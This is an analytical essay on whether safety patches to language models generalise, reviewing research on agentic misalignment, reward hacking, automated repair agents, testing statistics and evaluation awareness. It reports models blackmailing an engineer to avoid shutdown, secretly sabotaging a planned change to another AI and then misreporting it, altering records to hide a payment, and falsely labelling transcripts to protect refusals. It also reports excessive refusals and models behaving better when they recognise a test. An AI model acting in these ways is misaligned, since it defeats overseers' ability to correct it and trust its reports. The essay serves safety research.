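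Arbital compares this to an episode in earlier AI research. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but an earthquake can also set off the alarm, so news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic had to keep adding exceptions. Causal models, which treat the burglar and the earthquake as separate causes of the alarm, produce all the right inferences from one simple structure. The researchers needed so many patches because they were using the wrong kind of description.

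If a simple structure of this kind exists for the behaviour that developers want, finding it would end the series of patches. Arbital argues that human values probably lack such a structure because they have many independent parts, and getting one right doesn't help with the others. It also predicts that fixes found by trial and error at one level of ability will probably fail at a much higher level. In the toy case, a more capable system might discover a harmful option that scores 11. The developers could not have tested a penalty for that option because no earlier system could have carried it out.

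### Can a system learn the point of a patch?

The researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted the problem but suggested a way round it. If a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, its owner might forbid it to break white vases, then add another rule when it breaks a blue one. Armstrong proposed that the robot could treat these rules as examples and learn the general rule against breaking vases. He hoped that enough varied examples might let a system work out very different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children. He left open whether this is possible, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

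The proposal works best when the rule people intend is also the simplest one that fits their examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But suppose people press a button to reward a system whenever its behaviour pleases them. "Make people press the button" fits the examples as well as "please people" does, and it is probably simpler. A system that learns the button rule may find ways to get the button pressed without pleasing anyone.

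Another objection is that language models may not be maximisers. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning requires a model to rank every possible action and take the best. If a model mostly acts from learned habits, a patch that weakens a bad habit can help without covering every variant of it, and may weaken similar habits too.

Reinforcement learning weakens this objection because it rewards results. A model rewarded for passing tests on coding tasks may have learned to look for anything that passes them, and to try another trick when one fails. Developers also now give models long tasks that require planning and getting around obstacles. How closely a model fits Yudkowsky's premises probably depends on its training and its task, so researchers have to measure how far each repair extends beyond the failure that prompted it.

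### Systems more capable than people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a stronger view about superhuman AI. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book on its dangers, the page *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* calls the current approach "a dead end from an alignment and robustness perspective". They believe safe superhuman AI would take different tools and a much better understanding of the systems, though they don't think it is impossible in principle. They point out that nobody knows exactly why chatbots have threatened users or why models in experiments have resisted shutdown, so nobody can tell which of these failures have worrying causes.

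Soares has also argued that no test can reproduce the situation that matters most. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse absolute power, so it makes him mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still overpower him, so his conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, testing a system that can't yet escape human control doesn't reproduce the situation of one that can. To predict behavior in the second situation from behavior in the first, developers would need a theory of how the system thinks, and that theory would have to be right the first time.

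Soares doubts that a new theory would be enough. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for two centuries, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, and the only early warnings were small anomalies such as the one in Mercury's orbit. If he is right, a good explanation is necessary for trusting a patch on such an AI system but may not be sufficient.

Experiments on today's models can't settle a claim about systems that could overpower the people testing them. But the argument does give developers a reason to consider a model's level of ability when deciding whether to rely on a patch. A patch that worked on one model might fail on its successor because the successor is more capable, even if the company trained both the same way.

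### Training on actions and training on reasons

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios where they could act on their own. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and blackmailed him over an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause of this behavior and tried to repair it.

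Anthropic's researchers considered three causes. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, but the scenarios required a model to use tools.

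Some of their evidence supports this quite directly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Misconduct also fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new repairs, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning had caused the problem. But that experiment used only tasks intended to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the effects of training in coding or other skills.

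The researchers tested most of the repairs on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its misconduct rate over three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without any repair, the rate was 22%. They first had Claude generate scenarios similar in structure to the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts (about 30 million tokens) in which the model didn't take the harmful option, and fine-tuned on them. This reduced misconduct only to 15%, although the dataset was large and every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

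They then added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote the example replies, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model declined the harmful option in both sets of examples, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of the new set reduced misconduct to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so differences in the amount of data don't explain the benefit.

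The most surprising result was that training on 3 million tokens of conversations about ethical dilemmas, which hardly resembled the test, reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the dilemma conversations, a user asks Claude for advice. Claude uses no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests who should make it.

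Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the procedure that produced these conversations. In the final step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no repair. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. So the repair depends on something in the rewritten replies. The researchers think it is the ethical reasoning, but the rewriting may also have changed the replies' tone, detail and general quality, and this experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

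### Away from the test

A model's behavior in situations the researchers didn't prepare for matters more than a low score on the three scenarios, so they also had another AI system test the models in many kinds of situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice showed less overall misconduct than the models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios. This is the fairest comparison in the study because all these models started from Sonnet 4 and differed only in the added training.

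Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios but had received the newer kinds of safety training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show which part of the training made Opus better. It does show that models with almost identical scores on the blackmail test can behave very differently elsewhere.

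Training on test-like cases also makes the test less informative. Before the repair, a high blackmail rate was a sign of a wider problem. Afterwards, the rate is low whether or not that problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues still consider such training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a model's weakness to one particular trick, where only the tested behaviour needs fixing.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, carefully made set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat-based safety tasks, and misconduct fell faster during training even though the model never needed the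 tools. All of these repairs improved behavior in situations their training examples didn't cover. A developer who accepted the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument without qualification wouldn't have expected this.

### Who understands the repair?

When Claude explains why blackmail is wrong, it gives a reason for its own conduct, but it doesn't explain why training on such reasons changed that conduct or when the change will fail. That explanation has to come from the researchers, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have a complete one: "Several of our findings are empirical observations without complete mechanistic explanations." For example, they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than chats with the same content. They say such gaps limit their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

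The researchers have a partial explanation. If the model was falling back on stories from pretraining, better stories should improve its conduct, and they did. But the researchers remain unsure what the stories need to contain. They wrote many of them to show an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm, and they acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

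Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a more controlled test of whether reasons affect how far training generalizes. Before fine-tuning, they trained two copies of a small model on different documents. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses as a liking for affordable things, the other as a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. On unrelated subjects, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have determined what each copy learned from it.

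They applied the method to two models with 32 billion parameters, using documents about self-preservation and simple conversations that showed good behaviour. In scenarios where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced misconduct to 48% and 14%. But with much more fine-tuning data, this simpler method matched the first on one of the models.

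Li and colleagues also compared reasons with rules. They wrote three guides containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the guide with reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct. Models trained on only the five rules sometimes twisted a safety rule to justify a harmful action, and one model did so in 20% of cases. Adding detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. Because detailed rules also helped, some of the benefit that Kutasov and colleagues attribute to reasons may come from fuller guidance of any kind.

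A more recent experiment found a limit to what documents can do. Earlier research had shown that when models learn to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task such as a badly written test, they can start misbehaving in many unrelated ways. It had also shown that telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable can prevent this spread. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to achieve the same protection in advance, with documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but they still misbehaved widely once they had learned to exploit tasks. Instructions during training prevented this in the same setting.

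Jose and Stastny found that documents can steer later learning predictably when they create a new association, but don't easily override one that a model already has. That would fit the cheese experiment, since a model has probably learned no strong connection between cheese and affordability for the documents to override. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed tasks. It is more worrying for developers that questioning the models would have suggested that the repair had worked.

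### New failures in repaired models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (July 2026) reported new kinds of misconduct in recent models from six companies. They wrote fictional scenarios, used an AI "auditor" to play the people and computer systems in them, and read the transcripts. Several of the models were Claude versions from Opus 4.5 onward, which had all received the kinds of training that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

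In one scenario, a model works as a research agent for a team that plans to alter another AI system. The model has objected out of concern for that system's welfare, and the team leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros so that the planned change would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. The five Claude models in the comparison interfered in 39 of 100 runs but always told the team.

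In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to help him hide from investors a payment to himself. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 changed company records in a way that could hide evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, and the later Opus 4.8 in 1. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake, leaking information from the founder's laptop to warn his investors when it could have just refused to help.

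The Claude models did worst when Lynch and colleagues asked them to label other models' behaviour. Companies increasingly use such labels to choose training data and detect misconduct. Each model read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, for example because it would have helped with mass surveillance. It only had to label whether the Claude model in the transcript had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would serve as examples of what to avoid, which would make future models more likely to refuse, the error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused most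 of the errors.

Lynch and colleagues tried to repair this with stricter instructions, which defined a model that refuses as non-compliant even if its reasons are ethical. The error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7% for Mythos Preview, and to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the other Claude models. In one remaining error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took "operator" to mean Anthropic rather than the person giving the instructions, so that a refusal could count as obedience. After the researchers closed one loophole in the wording, the model used another, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

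The repair also had a side effect. With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview failed to give a valid label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused the task. Anthropic allows such refusals, and an honest refusal is better than a false label, but a company that needed the labels would still lack them. In a separate test with the original definition, the researchers added an option to decline. Most answers from the Claude models then used that option, but the models still chose the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

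These failures show that the repairs described in *Teaching Claude Why* didn't remove every tendency to act against the people in charge. We can't tell from them how much the repairs helped, because Lynch and colleagues didn't run the scenarios on the earlier, unrepaired Claude models. A model with stronger ethical convictions may be more likely to falsify a label to protect conduct it approves of, but nobody has tested whether the training had this effect. A test would need repaired and unrepaired versions of the same model to label the same transcripts.

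Lynch and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as rates for ordinary use or as a ranking of companies. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted many scenarios to the models they tested, so a model may have a low rate only because they didn't find a scenario that would make it fail. The labelling transcripts involved values that Claude models often defend, which may partly explain why other companies' models made fewer errors. Low rates on older tests need similar caution, since Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

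### Repairs found by automated researchers

Kutasov and colleagues looked for a cause and then chose repairs to suit it. AI agents can also try many repairs and keep whichever score best. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this approach on ten failures, including deception, flattery, social bias and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single processor.

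The agents could see their scores on three to five sets of tests, called benchmarks, but not the test questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined each benchmark's share with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. Agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark to get a good score. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

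Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for reward hacking. These figures somewhat overstate the true improvement, because each comes from the best of many attempts, typically about 150, and some attempts score well by luck. Better evidence comes from testing each failure on an additional benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untreated model on the hidden one. The improvement also carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and it appeared in almost all of their tests with an AI auditor that invented new situations.

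How far these results generalize depends on how much the hidden benchmarks differed from the tasks the agents used. The difference was substantial for instructions hidden in documents, where the agents trained on text tasks while the hidden benchmark had the model using tools. For power-seeking, the hidden benchmark used other games from a collection the agents had already used, so success there is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations.

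Chen and colleagues also tested agents that could see only one benchmark. For hidden instructions, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it had targeted. On two others, it closed the gap by 2.0% and widened it by 11.9%. They repeated the experiment for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, with 24 agents and three different target benchmarks. Each group improved on its own target, but on average the winning methods did almost nothing on the others. A developer who had looked only at the target benchmark could not have told these repairs from the ones that carried over.

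Some of the narrow repairs worked by making the model refuse more. The researchers tested for this with harmless requests, and they rejected methods that increased refusals. On one benchmark, the rejected methods typically closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. The same thing happened when agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misconduct at once in larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0, and 69 of the 73 rejections involved excessive refusals. The best accepted method was right at the refusal limit, and its counterpart on a 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001 points.

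Here the agents looking for repairs fit Yudkowsky's premises better than most of the models they were repairing. They searched for a high score and had many ways to get one, but the score didn't quite measure what the researchers wanted. When the researchers set a limit to block excessive refusals, the agents went as close to it as they could. The limit worked because the researchers had foreseen this shortcut, but the agents could still have chosen repairs with side effects that the researchers hadn't thought to measure. The tests for general ability were also rather coarse. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

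The agents also had to describe each method and their reasons for it before they saw any results, which prevented them from inventing a rationale afterwards. But a good score doesn't show that a method worked for the reason they gave. The researchers examined which components mattered for flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning alone closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding a term that trains the model to match the answers of a reference version of itself raised this to 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, and the results don't explain why the added term helps.

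In another test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 examples, they closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but the agents had spent 60 hours optimising for the same kind of audit that measured their success. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the hidden benchmarks that repairs work beyond the failures that prompted them. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that agents can't search for a repair until somebody has noticed the failure and built a way to measure it.

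## How much can testing establish without an explanation?

In Chen and colleagues' study, automated agents found repairs that raised scores on tests the agents had never seen, but nobody established why the repairs worked. Some philosophers hold that a good enough track record can justify relying on a system without such an explanation. How good the record has to be depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

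### Reliability as a justification

Most people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that this trust is justified because sight usually produces true beliefs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this idea to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't need to know how the algorithm reached the output. The same argument applies to a safety patch, except that the outputs need to be acceptable rather than true.

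Durán uses "reliability" to mean what an algorithm would usually do over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up, so it isn't the same as a test score. He calls the evidence for it reliability indicators and sorts them into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes error rates, checks against independent data and the past success of the methods used. The second is scientific practice, which includes the knowledge of the experts involved and whether the algorithm's categories fit what is known about its subject. The third is social, and includes replication and debate among people who might reject the algorithm. No single indicator is decisive, and Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict.

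Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On more than 1,850 ID photos, it scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original score didn't come from memorising photos. Durán still thinks nobody should believe its classifications. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about crime supports identifying criminals by their faces.

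Durán had to know about crime to dismiss that score, but not about how the network works internally. So his view doesn't support the claim that passing tests is enough. For patches, it would require the developer to know a good deal about how people misuse chatbots and how safety training tends to fail, and to let outsiders check the results. The developer would not have to explain what the patch changed in the weights.

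### When an update interrupts the record

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgment of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Reliability can also differ between two versions of one system.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis, then enters the same details for a similar patient after an update and gets a different one. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for experts' inability to tell, by inspecting the system, why an update changed its output for the same input. Even small changes to the training data or the order of the examples can substantially alter the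 resulting model.

A reliabilist can answer that the developer should retest each version. Hatherley agrees that this is essential but doesn't think it solves the problem, because an average can improve while particular answers get worse. He discusses a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 95% of cases and the new one in 96%. The new version's errors could all fall on cases the old version got right, which would make the compatibility score 91/95, or about 96%. Users who had learned when to rely on the old version would then trust the new one in some cases where it is wrong. Researchers have found that updates can sharply reduce how well people and systems perform together until the people adjust.

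Chatbot users probably don't study refusals closely enough to form such habits, but other developers may. A company that has built an outside filter to cover a model's known gaps needs to know whether an update has moved them, and it can't learn that from a better overall score. Publishing the cases that changed would help, even if no one explained the changes. But the new version has no record of use yet, so its developer needs to know how much a test can establish before the next update.

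### What a clean record shows

Suppose a patched model fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it, and that one use doesn't affect another. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same assumptions. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

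p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

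Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure during a period t₀, the probability of getting through a further period t without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. If we count uses instead of hours, then after 3,000 trials without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 3,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, those 3,000 uses take about 26 seconds.

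Butler and Finelli considered aircraft, whose designers wanted a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies of a system that reliable at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a month in use, and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

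A language model falls between these cases. A developer can run many copies at once, so testing 30 million short prompts may be feasible. But 30 million eight-hour agent tasks would take about 27,000 years of running time. Even with 10,000 copies, they would take nearly three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

Someone also has to judge whether each answer was a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, a clean record supports a bound of only 6/n. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, a test of 30 million prompts will produce about 30,000 false alarms for people to check. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made far longer tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the judging then limited what the tests could show. The same problem arises in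 tests of language models when the judge is a model. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, for example, the judge model classed single-letter answers as unsafe.

An observer can draw a stronger conclusion from testing if they already have a good reason to expect few failures. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. That person would have to more or less believe in those odds before the test began, and would need a scientific basis for that belief.

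A method's past success is weak evidence that its next patch will work. If a method has worked n times out of n, and we began with no opinion about how often it works, the expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight patches all held could therefore expect a 90% chance that the ninth will hold, provided that the ninth problem resembles the others. An explanation of why a patch works could justify much more confidence, if the explanation itself has survived good tests.

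Not every patch needs 30 million trials, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. A chatbot that mentions goblins once in a thousand conversations does little harm. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend designing the system around a critical computer so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British guidance for nuclear plants at the time was to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was called on, however good its record.

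### Testing after every patch

Developers test a model, patch the failures they find and test it again. Engineers have studied this cycle in ordinary software for decades. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 11% after the second and 0.26% after the third. Three more repairs only brought it down to 0.08%.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so programmers remove them first. Each later fault is harder to find, and removing it makes less difference. When a military command system had failed 40 times in testing, the total test time was 22 times the average time it could then run without failing. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once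 in 5,000 years of running.

That calculation assumes that repairs do no harm. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Strictly speaking, the earlier failure-free trials were of a different program. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the original, engineers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

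Further training can change any of a model's behaviours, so a developer who fine-tunes a model to stop it from giving lock-picking advice can't simply rely on 3,000 earlier clean trials on other kinds of request. If the developer knew that the patch affected only lock-picking, most of the old evidence would still apply. A filter outside the model comes closer to meeting that condition, because it leaves the weights unchanged and either passes an answer on or blocks it. It may block too much, but it can't train new misbehaviour into the model. When nobody can isolate a patch's effect, the only substitute for that knowledge is to repeat the old tests on the new version.

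### Choosing the patch that scored best

The 3/n rule also assumes that the developer chose the patch before seeing the results. Suppose instead that a developer tries 20 patches, all of which truly fail in 5% of cases, and tests each one on 100 cases. A typical patch will fail about five times. The chance that a particular patch fails no more than once is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

The chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰, or about 53%. The developer would then have a patch whose measured failure rate is 1% or less, even though it is no better than the others. With 150 attempts, the typical number for the agents in Chen and colleagues' study, the chance would be over 99%. These figures assume that the results are independent, but patches tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same ones, which usually makes such a lucky result less likely.

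This can happen even when the developer is honest. Durán observes that people can manufacture accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting an algorithm's settings, and that they choose the settings largely by judgment. When developers report the final score, they rarely say how many settings they tried.

Better testing can fix this problem completely, even if the developer doesn't know how the patch works. On 100 new cases, the winning patch has only a 3.7% chance of doing as well again by luck, and will probably fail about five times. But the new cases can be used this way only once. If the developer adjusts the patch after a bad result and tests it on the same cases again, they have started selecting on those cases too. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know how many patches the developer tried and how often they had already used the final test.

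### Matching on every test

A fresh test still covers only the conditions that somebody chose. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing therefore can't provide adequate assurance for widely used, general AI systems. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data yet compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Jain and colleagues saw this on a small scale when some of their letter-counting models learned a shortcut that failed only on strings unlike those used to fine-tune them.

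A safety patch could leave the same ambiguity. One patched model might refuse a request because the answer would help somebody build a weapon, and another because the wording resembles that of requests it was trained to refuse. If the test prompts have similar wording, both models will pass.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training may favour the cruder solution. Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which studies learning as Bayesian inference, a method that weighs every possible setting of the weights by the evidence for it. After n training examples, the theory gives each solution a cost of approximately

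nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is more probable. A crude solution has a higher L and a lower λ. The term for error grows in proportion to n, while the term for complexity grows much more slowly, so the crude solution can win when examples are few and lose when there are enough of them.

In an invented example, a crude solution has an average error 0.001 higher than a more accurate solution, but its complexity is lower by 10. The crude solution remains more probable until training has used about 117,000 examples. If it fails only in rarer situations, so that the difference in error is 0.0001, it remains more probable until about 1.4 million examples. A safety failure that occurs only in rare situations could therefore survive a lot of training, because it barely affects the average error.

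The formula applies to Bayesian inference rather than to the training procedure developers use, although researchers have found the theory a helpful guide to real networks. It also shows only that a crude solution can be favored, and nobody has measured how often safety patches produce one.

Developers can partly solve the problem by testing under more varied conditions, such as in other languages, in long conversations or with tools. Each new condition can reveal a difference between two models that earlier tests didn't distinguish. But developers have to think of each condition, and people who want to defeat a patch will look for the ones they missed.

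If a bridge has carried 100 tonnes, engineers can infer that it will carry 50, because they know that load is what matters and that a bridge's response changes gradually with load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. They add that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure the relevant differences between the environments.

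To predict how a patched model will behave in untested conditions, a developer would need to know which features of a request it responds to. This is knowledge of the mechanism, and testing more cases of the same kind can't replace it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may be unnecessary for alignment or too hard to obtain. They reply that a shallow understanding wasn't enough for earlier powerful and dangerous technologies. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an adequate understanding of large networks is possible.

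### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In that case, test results can be misleading even if the prompts match real requests in every respect the developer thought of.

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from acting covertly, and covert actions became rarer on their tests. The researchers also edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when these edits added or removed reasoning about being evaluated. So at least part of the good behaviour on such tests may depend on the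 models recognising that they are being tested, and the fall in covert actions doesn't by itself show how much the models would improve in ordinary use.

Tests can greatly overstate a patch's effect if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. A patch that only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 95% of them, would cut the measured rate tenfold, to 0.5%, but the model would behave as before when nobody was testing it. Running more trials would give a more precise estimate of its misbehaviour under testing, but not of its misbehaviour in ordinary use.

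In real models, the effect of noticing a test is less clear-cut. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led it to mention testing, and collected about 500 answers to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety limits. Its overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If awareness of testing caused the whole difference between 34.7% and 44.7%, the test overstated the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

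Those figures are correlations, and the requests that make a model suspect a safety test may also be the most obviously dangerous ones. To look for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took answers whose reasoning hadn't mentioned a test and inserted a sentence about one. Ten of the 11 sentences changed the model's willingness to comply in the predicted direction. In their main comparison, compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing the model's ability to follow instructions and one about testing its ability to refuse. Donnelly and colleagues cite other experiments on open models in which inserting or removing such statements had little or no effect, so the size of the problem probably depends on the model and the test.

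Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another model search its chain of thought for statements about testing. This misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Donnelly and colleagues report that when the UK AI Security Institute asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

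A model that can identify a test when asked may not have recognised it earlier. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) therefore computed a direction in the internal values of each of six open models that separates prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" from prompts that mention an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance in every model. But at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would. The test prompts and conversations also differed in subject and style, so the direction may partly detect those differences instead of the idea of being tested.

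Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

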